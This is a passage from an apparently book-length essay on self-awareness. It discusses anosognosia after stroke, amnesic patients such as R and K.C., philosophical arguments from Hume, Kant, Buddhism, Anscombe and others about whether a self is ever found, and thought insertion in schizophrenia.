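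Some knowledge of the paralysis may have remained. One of the patients, who had repeatedly failed to tie a shoelace, later told a student that she had tied it "with both hands", an odd detail to add. *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* mentions others who deny their paralysis but avoid tasks that need the paralysed limb.

Pouring cold water into Mrs M.'s left ear stimulated her organs of balance and, through them, parts of the right half of her brain. While the effect lasted, she said that the arm was hers, that it was paralysed, and that it had been for several days. A few hours later she again denied that it was paralysed and did not remember having admitted it.

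Another patient recovered for good. *Restoring awareness* (Besharati, Crucianelli and Fotopoulou, 2014) describes LM, also 76, who said she could walk and clap, and remembered washing and dressing herself on the ward, which she had not done. Her doctors filmed her answering questions about her paralysis and played her 90 seconds of the film. She said at once that she had not been very realistic, and she was still aware of the paralysis a month later. Many patients recover without help. In a study of 58 people with right-sided strokes, 38 per cent had anosognosia after three days, 18 per cent after a week and 5 per cent after six months. But LM recovered so suddenly that coincidence seems unlikely, and *Metacognition and Perspective-Taking in Alzheimer's Disease* reports that video also worked for two later patients, one of them 89 days after the stroke.

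### Why a patient might not notice

Many people with right-sided strokes ignore the left side of everything, and may shave only half their face. Doctors call this neglect. Neglect alone doesn't seem to explain why Mrs M. didn't recognise her paralysis, because Ramachandran's two comparison patients had neglect and knew that they were paralysed. Other researchers have found a patient with anosognosia and no neglect.

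A more popular account is that the patient's brain fails to check whether the movement happened. When a healthy person lifts an arm, the brain predicts what the movement will be like and compares that prediction with signals from the senses. If a stroke damages the comparison but leaves the intention and the prediction intact, the patient may experience a movement she only intended as one she has made.

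Besharati and colleagues describe two experiments that support this. In one, patients looked at a realistic false hand that did not move. Those with anosognosia were more likely to see it move when they had intended to move their own hand than when they expected someone else to move it for them. In the other, blindfolded patients tried to draw lines with the good hand and circles with the paralysed one. When healthy people draw lines with one hand and circles with the other, the lines become oval. The patients' lines did too, so they were trying to draw circles with the paralysed hand.

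The second experiment shows only that the intention survives, and the first is better evidence that the intention overrides what patients see. The account also explains why video might help, since LM was not trying to move her arm while she watched the film. It does not explain why Mrs M. thought the hand was her son's, or why patients still believe they can move after days of evidence and doctors telling them otherwise.

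Ramachandran suggested that the left half of the brain keeps a person's beliefs consistent by ignoring or explaining away awkward evidence, while the right half forces a revision when the evidence becomes too strong. On this theory, Mrs M.'s stroke had disabled the right half's check, and the cold water briefly restored it. In more recent versions, patients give too much weight to their beliefs from before the stroke and too little to what their senses now report. *Updating beliefs beyond the here-and-now* developed a test of how people revise beliefs about their own movements, and found it sensitive to anosognosia in 26 patients with right-sided strokes.

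Mrs M. could still revise some beliefs, since she had learned after her stroke that she was in hospital. If belief revision is the problem, it must fail selectively, perhaps only for beliefs about her own body. A patient known as ED fits this idea. She said she was "not so sure" she had had a stroke, but that she must have, because the doctors were the experts. She could accept the stroke as a fact other people had told her about herself, much as Perry might have accepted that John Perry was making a mess.

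The oldest explanation is that patients deny their paralysis because the truth is too painful to face. LM's depression score rose when she recovered her awareness, as one would expect if denial had been protecting her, but one would expect the same of anybody who discovers that she is paralysed. Ramachandran objected that people with left-sided strokes have just as much to be upset about and rarely deny it. That objection is now weaker, because left-sided strokes often damage speech and most tests of anosognosia are interviews, which may miss the condition in these patients. According to Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro (2025), in *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, a test that uses drawings found signs of it in 40 per cent of 33 patients with left-sided strokes.

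A better reason to doubt a purely emotional explanation is that the site of the damage matters. *The affective modulation of motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia* compared stroke patients' awareness of their paralysis before and after researchers induced negative emotion. Awareness changed less in patients with damage to certain areas, including the insula, a region deep in the side of the brain that helps us sense the body. The study concluded that neither motives nor faulty processing of movement is enough on its own to explain the condition. Most specialists now think that several faults combine, perhaps differently in different patients. Prigatano and Sherer (2020), who study head injuries, distinguish impaired self-awareness from denial as a way of coping in *Impaired Self-Awareness and Denial During the Postacute Phases*, though a patient who half knows and cannot bear to say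 so may sound just like one who doesn't know.

### Putting a number on it

Clinicians need to measure unawareness because patients who think they are well have little reason to do their exercises. *Insight and executive functions in acquired brain injury* (Sigala, Cobandag and colleagues, 2026) lists four kinds of measure.

The first is the interview. On a scale that Edoardo Bisiach and his colleagues published in 1986, a patient scores 0 if she mentions her paralysis when the doctor asks what is troubling her. She scores 1 if she mentions it only when asked about her limbs, 2 if she admits it only after the examination demonstrates it, and 3 if she never does. Mrs M. would have scored 3 before the cold water. The scale can mislead because a patient in severe pain may mention only the pain, and one who hears the same questions every week may learn the answers.

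Another method compares what patients predict with what they then do. If a woman expects to remember nine words out of ten and remembers three, the gap is six. In a third method, a clinician who knows the patient rates how aware she seems.

The fourth is the gap between the patient's ratings and those of a relative or carer. The test with drawings, known as the VATA-M, works this way. It shows eight actions that need both hands and four that need both legs, and the patient and her carer each rate her ability on a four-point scale. Suppose that 0 means no difficulty and 3 means that she can't do it at all. Her husband gives 3 to each of the two-handed actions and 2 to each of the others:

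8 × 3 + 4 × 2 = 32

She gives 0 to the two-handed actions and, like him, 2 to the others:

8 × 0 + 4 × 2 = 8

The discrepancy is 32 − 8 = 24. A discrepancy below 3.8 counts as aware, up to 8 as mild anosognosia, up to 16 as moderate, and anything higher as severe. She is therefore severely anosognosic, although she and her husband agree completely about her legs. Beccherle and colleagues say that some real patients show this pattern, and that the reverse is rarer.

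The method used greatly affects estimates of how common impaired self-awareness is. Besharati and colleagues cite a review in which estimates of anosognosia among stroke patients ranged from 1 to 77 per cent. Sigala and colleagues put impaired self-awareness at 30 to 50 per cent among people with moderate or severe head injuries, again depending partly on the method.

They also report that the four kinds of measure correlate only moderately with one another, so a patient who looks unaware on one will often, but not always, look unaware on another. They take this to mean that the measures capture partly different things, but four crude measures of a single ability would also agree only moderately. Elsewhere they give stronger evidence: how well patients notice their mistakes as they make them is not significantly correlated with how well they understand their disabilities in general. Patients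 can also say one thing and do another. One may tell the doctor that he shouldn't drive while his family reports that he keeps asking for the car keys.

### Aware of one thing and not another

Individual patients show more clearly that self-awareness has separate parts. Sigala and colleagues note that a patient may know that his memory is bad but not that his reasoning is. The best-studied example is an American known as Patient R. Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues tested him for almost every kind of self-awareness in the psychological literature (*Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage to the Insula, Anterior Cingulate*, 2012).

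In 1980 an infection destroyed about 90 per cent of R's insula and 99 per cent of his anterior cingulate cortex, along with much of his medial prefrontal cortex. Different researchers had proposed each of these regions as essential to self-awareness. He also lost the ability to form lasting new memories.

The researchers secretly rubbed black eye shadow on his nose and sat him in front of a mirror fifteen minutes later. He wiped it off and said, "I wonder how that got there?" He picked himself out of ordinary photographs without a mistake, including some taken decades after his injury, but recognised only half when the researchers cropped them to show only his face. When the interviewer asked what we might not know about ourselves, he laughed and said, "How can I tell you what I don't know?" When the researchers varied how much control he had over a box on a computer screen, he judged his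 control as accurately as healthy people did, and his scores for self-consciousness were normal.

R also could not smell anything and did not know it. Blindfolded, he sniffed a lemon and could not say what it was. Once he could see it, he said he could smell it, and explained, "I guess sight makes things easier." On a 43-item questionnaire, his rating of his sense of smell differed by 3.75 points from that of two researchers who knew him well, the largest gap. Yet he correctly described himself as a "normal person with a bad memory", although he underestimated how bad his memory was.

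R's case is strong evidence that most kinds of self-awareness can survive without the three regions. But his brain had about thirty years to adapt, so the regions may still contribute to self-awareness in other people. His case also shows that someone can pass nearly every test of self-awareness and still be completely unaware of one plain fact about himself.

The Canadian patient K.C. lost something that seems more central, the ability to recall any episode of his life. According to *Memory as Social Glue*, a motorcycle accident in 1981 destroyed nearly all of his hippocampus, a structure essential for remembering events. *Eliminating episodic memory?* adds that he could not imagine events in his future either. He still knew facts about himself from before the accident, much as other people know where they were born without remembering it. His intelligence was normal, and he was polite and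 friendly. He could say that he used to be an extroverted thrill-seeker, and other people agreed.

It is hard to say whether K.C. meets Locke's definition of a person, which requires knowing oneself as the same thinker over time. He could know that he was the man who had the accident, but he could not remember being that man, so the answer depends on whether Locke meant that a person must remember their past or only know about it. K.C. certainly had first-person thought, since he could describe himself as himself.

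He may have known his own character too. Klein (2014), in *Sameness and the self*, describes a patient, D.B., who could remember no event from his life but judged his own traits accurately, and says K.C. was similar. People apparently don't work out their traits by recalling events from their lives. R's knowledge of his character was less up to date. He rated himself as introverted, while his mother and sister rated him as more extroverted. His family said his description fitted the man they had known before 1980.

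### Somebody else has to know the truth

*Emotional Status in Relation to Metacognitive Self-Awareness and Level of Functional Disability* quotes a well-known clinical definition of self-awareness as the capacity to perceive the self "in relatively 'objective' terms" while keeping a sense of subjectivity. A doctor who applies this definition must assume that someone other than the patient knows the objective facts, which is reasonable for a paralysed arm or a lemon.

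It is less reasonable for much of what the questionnaires ask. Suppose a woman's arm is weak but not paralysed, and her ratings on the twelve actions add up to 20. Her husband, who is exhausted from looking after her, gives a total of 32, so she scores as having moderate anosognosia. A physiotherapist who has watched her do all twelve actions gives 24, so the same patient scores as having only mild anosognosia. Sigala and colleagues warn that such scores mix unawareness with the raters' own biases.

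When R and his mother disagreed about whether he was outgoing, the researchers sided with his mother because they had seen over many years how sociable he was. A disagreement about whether he was lonely would have been much harder to settle. Vazire's students, after all, judged their own anxiety more accurately than their friends did.

Healthy people also meet the clinical criterion easily. Even Colin would pass an interview about his arms and legs. Mrs M. fails the criterion, but she has first-person thought. When she said that she hadn't wanted to point, she knew whom she meant by "I". Wittgenstein's man took his neighbour's broken arm for his own after the accident, and Mrs M. made the reverse mistake about the hand.

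Philippi and colleagues also asked R how he knew that he had a sense of self. He said, "I know who I am, what I need, how to survive." They had nothing to check this answer against, though they could check what he said about lemons.

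## Hume looks inward and finds no self: the argument that no one is self-aware

Patient R told the researchers that he knew who he was. The Scottish philosopher David Hume might have asked him what he had noticed in himself that told him so. In *Of personal identity*, a section of Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he describes what he noticed when he looked. He came across a feeling of heat, a patch of shade, a pain or a moment of love. "I never can catch myself at any time without a perception," he wrote, and he never observed anything except the perception. (He used "perception" for anything that goes on in a mind, including feelings and thoughts.)

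Hume was writing against philosophers who thought that we are conscious of a self at every moment. Locke was close to this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that we have "an internal infallible Perception that we are". If Hume was right, there seems to be a short argument that nobody is self-aware:

1. To be self-aware is to be aware of a self.
2. Nobody is ever aware of a self.
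3. So nobody is self-aware.

The conclusion follows from the first two steps, so anyone who thinks Perry or Marta is self-aware has to reject one of those steps. The second step could be true because nobody finds a self by looking inward, or because there are no selves to find.

### What Hume's search shows

Hume searched only his own mind, and he knew this was a limitation. If someone else claimed to perceive "something simple and continu'd" in himself, Hume said, he could only allow that the man might be right and that the two of them were different. He then set such "metaphysicians" aside and declared that the rest of mankind were "nothing but a bundle or collection of different perceptions". He was generalising from one case, as Mill did about other minds, but anyone can check the claim against their own mind. A reader who does so will probably notice an itch, some words running through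 her head and perhaps a feeling of effort, but no further thing that she would call her self.

Hume also had an argument that did not depend on looking inward. He thought every real idea comes from an impression, by which he meant something felt or sensed. We suppose the self stays the same throughout life, so the impression behind the idea would have to stay the same too. No impression does, because pains, pleasures, griefs and joys come and go. He concluded that we have no such idea of the self. This argument is weaker than the one from looking inward, because a thing can last without giving us a constant impression. A man can recognise his house every evening without having looked at it all day.

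Hume also explained why people believe in a self. When the mind passes easily along a series of closely related things, it mistakes the series for one unchanging thing. A parish whose brick church falls down may build a new one of stone, in a modern style, and call it the same church, although only its relation to the parishioners is the same. Hume thought we treat our perceptions this way because they resemble and cause one another. He compared the mind to a republic, which can change its members and even its laws and still be the same republic.

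A year later he was less happy with this. In an appendix to the *Treatise*, which Hume's *Selections on Personal Identity* reprints, he still denied that he could find a self. He asked the reader to imagine a mind reduced below the life of an oyster, with only one perception, such as hunger. If there is no self to be aware of in that mind, he said, adding more perceptions will not supply one. But he could no longer explain what makes a bundle of perceptions one bundle. He thought each perception could exist on its own, and that the mind never perceives any real connection between separate things. He could not give up either principle, or reconcile them with his account of how perceptions join together, and he called the problem a labyrinth.

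*Hume's Fictional Impression of Self* points out a further puzzle. In Book II of the *Treatise*, Hume wrote that an impression of ourselves is "always intimately present with us". He may have meant something different by "self" there, since his section on identity had already distinguished the self as we think about it from the self as it figures in our passions and our concern for ourselves. A man who is ashamed of his manners is concerned about himself, even if he finds nothing inside him that stays the same.

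### Kant: the "I" that presents nothing

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant agreed with Hume that introspection does not present the self as an object, but he also held that "the 'I think' must be able to accompany all my representations". For example, if four people each hear one note of a four-note tune, none of them hears the tune. A woman who hears all four notes can hear it, because she can say of each note that she heard it. On Kant's view, her experiences can form one course of experience only if she can think of them as hers.

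According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Kant held that the "I" in "I think" is purely formal. It joins the woman's experiences together, but she cannot learn from it what sort of thing she is. Kant therefore accepted the second step of the argument, if a self means an object that a person can find by looking inward. He rejected the first step because he thought people are aware of their experiences as their own without finding any such object.

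This also fits Hume's difficulty, which was that he had a collection of perceptions and could not find what tied them together. Kant answered that nobody would have such a collection to examine unless they could already claim its contents as their own. His answer leaves open what kind of thing does the claiming, and Kant thought we could not learn this from the "I think".

### The chariot and the self-model

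Failing to find a self does not show that there isn't one. The young Wittgenstein compared the self to an eye, which sees but does not see itself, and not seeing our own eyes is no reason to think we have none. Buddhist philosophers went further than Hume's report and argued that what we call the self does not exist.

In an early discourse, the *Anattalakkhaṇa Sutta*, the Buddha goes through five things that make up a person: the body, feelings, perceptions, impulses and consciousness. He argues that if the body were a person's self, the person could decide how it should be, and it would not fall ill. He makes the same argument about the other four. He then asks his monks whether each of the five is permanent. They say it isn't, and agree that it would be wrong to think of something that changes and brings suffering as "my self".

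Much of this is hard to deny, since nobody chooses all of their feelings. But the conclusion that there is no self follows only if we also assume that a person consists of nothing but the five things, and that a self would have to be permanent and under its owner's control. Someone who thinks they are simply a human being, who changes and doesn't fully control their body, has no reason to accept the second assumption.

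A later Buddhist text, *The Questions of King Milinda*, deals with something closer to the everyday idea of a person. The monk Nāgasena tells the king that "Nāgasena" is only a name and that no person corresponds to it. The king asks who, then, wears the robes and keeps the rules. Nāgasena asks how the king travelled there, and the king says he came by chariot. They agree that the chariot is not the pole, axle, wheels or any other part, and that it is nothing apart from them. The king concludes that people use the word "chariot" because the parts are there, and Nāgasena replies that his own name works the same way.

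It is still true that the king came by chariot. If persons exist as chariots do, Nāgasena can be hungry and know it. The British philosopher Derek Parfit argued similarly in 1984 that a person's existence consists in the existence of a brain and body and a series of related events. He added that we could describe reality completely without claiming that persons exist.

McDowell objected that the description would have to include memories, and that we cannot describe a memory without mentioning the person whose memory it is. When a woman remembers having toothache, she seems to know that she is the one who had it. Parfit's supporters can reply that she only seems to know this, and that the seeming is one of the events in the series. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science says that Parfit's reductionism is not a popular view. Even if it is true, the woman still feels the toothache and remembers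 it afterwards.

In *Being No One* (2003), the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger claimed that there are no such things as selves and that nobody has ever been or had one. In his view, there is only an organism whose brain builds a model of that organism. He calls the model transparent because the organism looks through it without noticing that it is a model. People therefore take themselves to be in direct contact with a self.

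The rubber-hand illusion shows that the brain does something similar for the body. In the illusion, as the Open Encyclopedia describes it, people watch a brush stroke a rubber hand while another brush strokes their own hidden hand in time with it, and they report feeling the touch on the rubber hand. In a related virtual reality experiment, people identify with a whole mannequin.

These illusions show that people's sense of their own bodies depends on processes that can go wrong, but not that the model has nothing to be right or wrong about. A map that puts the station on the wrong side of town can still be a map of a real town. Metzinger accepts that the organism exists but denies that it is a self or contains one. He may well be right if a self has to be something over and above the organism. But when a hungry organism's model represents it as hungry, the organism has learned something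 true about itself.

### What if Hume had found one?

Suppose that Hume had searched again and noticed something calm and constant behind his perceptions. How would he have known that it was him?

The German philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte, who wrote soon after Kant, raised a problem of this sort, at least as the philosophers of the Heidelberg School read him. When I reflect on myself, I have to know that the self I am reflecting on is the one doing the reflecting. I cannot learn this merely by having that self in view. Shoemaker later gave the argument a sharper form, which runs roughly as follows:

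1. Suppose that I know I am sad because I perceive an inner object and see that it is sad.
2. This tells me that *I* am sad only if I take the object to be me.
3. To do that, I must already know something about myself, such as that I have some feature which the object also has.
4. If I learned this by perceiving an inner object too, I would again have to know that the object was me.

I must know some things about myself without first recognising an object as me. Mach, for example, could discover on the bus that the shabby man in the mirror was himself because he already knew some things about himself, such as that he had just got in and was looking straight ahead. If he had needed another reflection to learn these things, he would have had to recognise himself in that one too.

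Shoemaker noticed a second problem. If I knew about my sadness by recognising an inner object, I could mistake another object for it, and it would make sense to notice some sadness and wonder whose it was. Wittgenstein's man with the broken arm could sensibly ask whose arm it was, but not whose pain he was feeling.

Someone might reply that mistakes are impossible because each person's inner sense reaches only his own self. Harold Noonan, in *The First Person and “The First Person”*, considers two explanations for this limit. Perhaps a barrier hides other people's selves from me, but then I could sense them if the barrier were removed. Or perhaps my inner sense could only ever detect my own thoughts, as sight detects colours and not sounds. Your thoughts would then be as unlike mine as sounds are unlike colours, and it would be a mystery why we call them both thoughts.

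The argument proves that self-awareness could not start with finding an inner object, or consist only in finding one, though such an object may still exist. Hume's failure to find a self therefore matters less than it seemed to, because he could have succeeded only if he was already self-aware. Fichte concluded that everybody has an immediate acquaintance with himself that does not come from reflection. That is one possible account of how self-awareness starts, but the argument requires only that some self-knowledge does not rest on recognising oneself.

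### Anscombe in the tank

Hume and Kant asked what a person finds when he looks inward, whereas Anscombe asked what the word "I" does, and her answer seems even more damaging to the idea of a self. In *La première personne*, the French translation of her 1975 essay "The First Person", she imagines floating in a tank of tepid water, unable to see or speak, anaesthetised all over, with no part of her body able to touch another. In this state she tells herself, "I won't let this happen again!"

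She evidently still knows what she means by "I". She thought that if the word picks something out the way a name or the word "this" does, she would need some conception of that thing, and it would have to be present to her. In the tank she cannot sense her body, and only her thinking seems to be present. So if "I" refers to anything, it refers to what the French philosopher René Descartes thought he was, a thing whose whole nature is to think.

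Anscombe could not accept this. To keep using "I" for such a thing, she would have to know that the thinker of one thought was also the thinker of the next. She could not even rule out that she was ten thinkers thinking in unison, or not quite in unison, which she said might explain the confusion she sometimes felt. She avoided the problem by denying that "I" refers to anything.

The eleventh-century Persian philosopher Avicenna had used a similar story for the opposite purpose. He imagined a newly created man floating in a void with all his senses disabled, who would still be aware of himself. Avicenna concluded that the self is not a bodily thing that we know through the senses. Wittgenstein thought this kind of reasoning comes from misunderstanding statements like "I am in pain." In his view, a person who says this does not identify anything, but because he does not first identify a body,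 we are tempted to think he has identified something without a body.

Anscombe denied less than her critics sometimes suppose. She accepted that if someone says "I am hungry", the statement is true if and only if that person is hungry. Haddock (2019), in *I am NN*, argues that she was rejecting the idea that "I" expresses knowledge that lets its user distinguish one object from all others. That idea came from the German logician Gottlob Frege, who thought that a name refers to its object through some way in which the object is presented. *Re-reading Anscombe on ‘I’* (2018) likewise takes her to mean that "I" does not refer in this demanding sense.

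The best-known reply comes from the British philosopher Gareth Evans, who thought "I" should be compared to "here". A woman who wakes in total darkness, with no idea where she is, can wonder whether it is safe here without first picking out the place. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Evans thought that "here" and "I" each stand at the centre of a network, in which information about the place or oneself comes in by special routes and actions go out. In the tank the information has stopped coming in, but if Anscombe felt a pinch, she would know at once who had been pinched.

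Noonan agrees, relying on Kaplan's rule that "I" refers to the speaker. The rule works in the tank because it does not require the speaker to have any information. Yet Noonan thinks the comparison with "here" partly vindicates Anscombe. "Here" can fail to pick out a single place, because places overlap. Noonan imagines surgeons dividing a brain and transplanting each half, so that two people walk away. On one description, both people shared a body before the operation, so "I" spoken by that body would not have picked out just one of them. This is a good reason to doubt that "I" can never fail, but it gives us no reason to worry about everyday uses of the word.

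Whether or not Anscombe was right about "I", she did not think her argument made anyone less self-conscious. She thought it was nonsense to treat self-consciousness as consciousness of a *self*, a mistake that came from misreading the word "oneself". If each person had a self that he called "I", she argued, we could ask what guarantees that he always picks out the right one. But she considered self-consciousness real, something that users of "I" have and her imaginary users of "A" may lack. She therefore rejected the first step of the sceptical argument, even though she argued that "I" names no inner thing. Li (2025), in *‘Subjectless’ Subjectivity*, compares her with Jean-Paul Sartre, who also described a consciousness of oneself that has no self as its object.

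### Whose perceptions were they?

The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm objected that Hume reported his findings in the first person. Hume wrote that he stumbled on heat and shade, not just that they occurred, so he was aware of them as his own. He used the first person even when he denied having a self, writing that he was certain there was "no such principle in me".

Hume could reply that this is only a habit of language. The German writer Georg Christoph Lichtenberg remarked that we should say "it thinks" rather than "I think", just as we say "it is raining". But in this style, Hume could have reported only that there had been heat, shade and pain, and no self. To call these a bundle, he also needed to say that they belonged to one mind, and he admitted in the appendix that he did not know how to explain that.

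Chisholm's point does not bring back the self as an inner object. The Open Encyclopedia distinguishes being aware of an object from being aware that something is the case. A woman may be aware that her train is late without seeing the train. Likewise, Hume could be aware that he was warm without finding a separate thing called Hume. Being aware that he himself was warm is already first-person thought, and his search does not suggest that he lacked it.

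Some philosophers think that Hume did perceive himself but did not recognise himself. They argue that anyone who sees the redness of a tomato sees the tomato, so if being warm is a property of Hume, he noticed himself when he noticed the warmth. Shoemaker replied that introspection is not a kind of perception, so the comparison with the tomato does not hold.

A stronger version appeals to the body, which we feel as well as see. A woman sitting in the dark can tell that her legs are crossed and that her left foot hurts. Bill Brewer argued that a pain is a property of the person who has it and that she also feels it at a place in her body, so she perceives her body as herself. Locke had similarly said that a man's limbs are part of himself because he feels their heat and cold, and that a severed hand is no more a part of him than the most distant piece of matter.

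Michael Martin objected that if bodily feeling made it obvious that my body is me, I could not sensibly wonder whether it is, as Descartes did. Anscombe also loses bodily feeling in the tank but goes on having first-person thoughts. And a person can badly misjudge where her own body ends, as Mrs M. did when she decided that the hand in her lap was her son's. Feeling one's body is probably the most common way of being aware of oneself, but it cannot be the only one.

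### The person who eats and sleeps

In *Awareness and Identification of Self*, the American philosopher David Rosenthal starts with what he calls a mundane answer, that the self we are aware of in everyday life is the living creature that "walks, talks, sleeps, and eats". He thinks something in this spirit is correct.

Many philosophers have found the answer too dull to be right. Descartes thought that he could not be a living creature made of flesh, because he could doubt that anything physical existed, including his body, but could not doubt that he himself existed. On his shopping trip, Perry could doubt that he was the shopper with the torn sack and could not doubt that he existed, yet he was that shopper all the same. Being able to doubt one and not the other doesn't settle whether there are two things, because we can think of one thing in two ways.

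The other complaint is that pointing to a living creature does not explain what holds a person's experiences together. On Rosenthal's everyday answer, the hunger, the warmth and the thought about supper at least all belong to the same animal. Scientists still have to explain how the animal's brain combines them, but the answer avoids one of Hume's odder conclusions. Hume said that he could truly be said not to exist during sound sleep, because he had no perceptions then. On Rosenthal's view, he still existed while he slept, because the living animal did.

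Once we take the self to be a living person, the sceptical argument is flawed because no single meaning of "aware of a self" makes both its steps true. The phrase can mean aware of a special inner object, or simply aware of oneself. Hume was probably right that nobody finds such an object, but self-awareness does not require finding one, so the first step is false in that sense. In the other sense the first step is true but the second is false, since anyone who notices that she is hungry and makes herself a sandwich is aware of herself.

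Hume's search therefore supports a narrower conclusion. Nobody seems able to observe an inner self apart from his own thoughts and feelings, and observing one wouldn't make anyone self-aware. This is equally true of Perry, Colin and the woman with the sandwich, so it can't help anyone decide which people are self-aware. It also doesn't cast doubt on what Colin wrote in his journal about his brother and his career, since none of that was about an inner self of this kind.

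Hume's report still depends on the unexamined assumption that every perception he stumbled on was his own.

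## A patient says the thoughts in her head are someone else's: is everyone self-aware all the time?

Some people with schizophrenia say that some of the thoughts in their minds belong to somebody else. Psychiatrists call this thought insertion. Guillot (2016), in *I Me Mine*, quotes a patient who looked out of the window and thought that the garden looked nice, until the thoughts of the television presenter Eamonn Andrews came into her mind. She said he "treats my mind like a screen" and flashes his thoughts onto it like a picture.

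The American law professor Elyn Saks, who has schizophrenia, felt when she was young that houses were putting ideas into her head. In *The Center Cannot Hold* (2007), she also describes her father telling her off when she was seven or eight. She writes that her mind seemed to slide away like a sand castle in the surf, and that "the 'me' becomes a haze".

Hume assumed that the heat and the love he noticed were his own. These patients' reports suggest that a person can notice a thought without being aware of it as her own. If so, they are a problem for philosophers who hold that every conscious experience includes an awareness of oneself, so that people are self-aware whenever they are awake or dreaming.

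### Counting cigarettes

The French philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre imagined counting the cigarettes in a case. His mind is on the cigarettes and he is not thinking about himself, but if someone asks what he is doing, he answers at once that he is counting. Sartre thought that he was aware of his counting all along, without attending to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenological Approaches to Self-Consciousness* quotes this example to explain this kind of awareness, called pre-reflective self-consciousness. In his view, it is part of the counting, not a separate state of mind, and no conscious experience can exist without it.

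The Danish philosopher Dan Zahavi defends a similar view. In *The Experiential Self* (2011), he asks the reader to imagine seeing a green apple, then seeing a yellow lemon, then remembering the lemon. Seeing the apple and remembering the lemon are different kinds of experience with different objects, but both appear to the same person in a way they can appear to no one else. Zahavi calls this "for-me-ness".

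In *For-Me-Ness*, Zahavi and Kriegel say they think that being the one who has an experience makes a difference to how it feels. They don't regard this difference as an extra ingredient of experience, like the taste of lemon, and they think nobody could experience it by itself. They therefore agree with Hume that he could never catch himself without a perception. Their claim goes beyond the obvious point that every experience requires someone to have it, as riding requires a horse.

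The cigarette example does not prove that much, because the question "What are you doing?" may create the awareness it seems to reveal, as may the passenger's question to Morin's absent-minded driver. Philosophers compare this to a refrigerator light, which a child might think is always on because it is on whenever anyone opens the door. Schear, whom Zahavi and Kriegel discuss, points out that people can also say at once that the world is more than five minutes old, though they were hardly aware of that all along. He thinks the man with the cigarettes needs only the ability to think about himself when someone asks.

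Zahavi and Kriegel answer that people have had years to get used to the age of the world. A knock at the door is news to me, but the fact that I am hearing it isn't further news. This deals with Schear's example but not the refrigerator objection. Hearing the knock may put me in a position to say that I hear it, even if I was aware only of the knock until I reflected.

Zahavi explains in *Consciousness, Self-consciousness, Selfhood* (2018) that he relies more on another argument. Fichte and Shoemaker argued that finding an inner self depends on already being aware of oneself, and Zahavi thinks the same is true of reflecting on an experience. This is a good argument about experiences that people reflect on, but it does not obviously extend to those that nobody ever reflects on, such as a newborn's hunger.

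### What a newborn would have to think

David Rosenthal ties consciousness to self-awareness in a different way. He starts from the idea that a conscious state is one that a person is aware of being in, and explains this awareness as a further thought. When a woman consciously sees a red apple, her seeing is conscious because she also has a thought that she is seeing something red. The thought has to be about herself, since being aware that her husband sees an apple does not make his seeing conscious. If the further thought also had to be conscious, it would need another thought about it, and so on without end. Defenders of such theories avoid this by saying that the further thought is usually unconscious.

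According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Uriah Kriegel holds that a state is conscious if and only if it represents itself. On his view, the woman's seeing is a single state that is about the apple and, in the background, also about itself. Kriegel distinguishes an experience's quality, such as reddish or painful, which makes it the particular experience it is, from its being like something *for her*, which makes it an experience at all.

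Kriegel's view avoids a problem with Rosenthal's. On Rosenthal's view, a woman might have the further thought that she is in pain when there is no pain for the thought to be about, and it is hard to say whether she would then be suffering. On Kriegel's view, the pain represents itself, so it has to exist, though it might still represent itself wrongly.

The theories imply very different things about babies. If Rosenthal is right, a newborn feels hungry only if it can think that it is hungry. Many philosophers find it incredible that newborns have such thoughts, and just as incredible that they feel nothing. A defender can reply that the thought may be very crude, with no word for hunger and only the simplest way of marking the state as one's own. Peter Carruthers, who has defended a related theory, accepted that animals other than humans are not conscious.

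Kriegel's theory requires less of a baby, because the baby does not need a second thought about its hunger. But the hunger must represent itself, and it is hard to see how anyone could check whether it does.

According to Sartre and Zahavi, a newborn that feels anything is already self-conscious, even without language, a concept of itself or the ability to reflect. So are many animals. The encyclopedia's article on phenomenology cites evidence that babies have a primitive awareness of their own bodies from birth, and calls Sartre and Zahavi's view consistent with it. That evidence shows that babies keep track of their bodies, but not that each of their feelings includes an awareness of themselves. If Zahavi is right, a child who fails the mirror test at fifteen months has been self-conscious since her first sensation.

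### Whose thought is it?

The patient with Eamonn Andrews's thoughts seems to be a counterexample. She was conscious of the thoughts, and she said they were not hers.

The usual reply, developed by Shaun Gallagher and others, is that "mine" can mean two things. If a nurse lifts my arm, I feel that the moving arm is mine, but I don't feel that I am moving it. I have a sense of ownership without a sense of agency. Gallagher thinks that in thought insertion, the patient similarly loses the sense that she is producing the thought but keeps the sense that it is happening to her. Her complaint is evidence for this, since she objects to Andrews's thoughts only because they occur in her own head.

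One difficulty is that people often have thoughts they don't seem to produce. A man may have a tune stuck in his head, or suddenly remember an embarrassing party, without concluding that somebody else put it there. Zahavi replies that he always proposed that patients both lose the sense of agency and attribute the thought to someone else. He adds that he no longer thinks a disorder of agency is enough to explain the symptom.

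Humpston and Broome, in *Delusional Beliefs and Thought Insertion*, give a clinical reason to doubt the usual reply. Some patients say that an outside force makes them think certain thoughts, but that the thoughts are still their own. Humpston and Broome treat this as a problem with agency alone. In thought insertion, patients feel that they neither produce the thought nor own it. If so, the usual reply describes the first symptom rather than thought insertion.

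The complaint may also show less than Gallagher supposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that patients may keep only a sense of location, the sense that the thought is occurring in their own minds. Similarly, a man who finds a stranger's suitcase in his hall knows the hall is his but doesn't think the suitcase is. We could then take patients at their word when they deny that the thought is theirs. This also fits what Saks said, that the ideas were in her head and that the houses had put them there.

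Guillot describes the patients similarly. She distinguishes being aware of an experience from the inside, being aware of oneself, and being aware that the experience is one's own. In her view, a patient with an inserted thought is aware of it from the inside, as nobody else can be. The patient is also aware of herself, since she uses "I" and "my" normally, but she isn't aware that the thought is hers.

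Zahavi accepts that patients can lack this, and says he never claimed otherwise. He used "mineness" to mean only that an experience appears to one person as it appears to nobody else. He thinks healthy people are seldom aware of their experiences as their own in Guillot's sense; when he runs for a bus, for example, he is aware of the bus.

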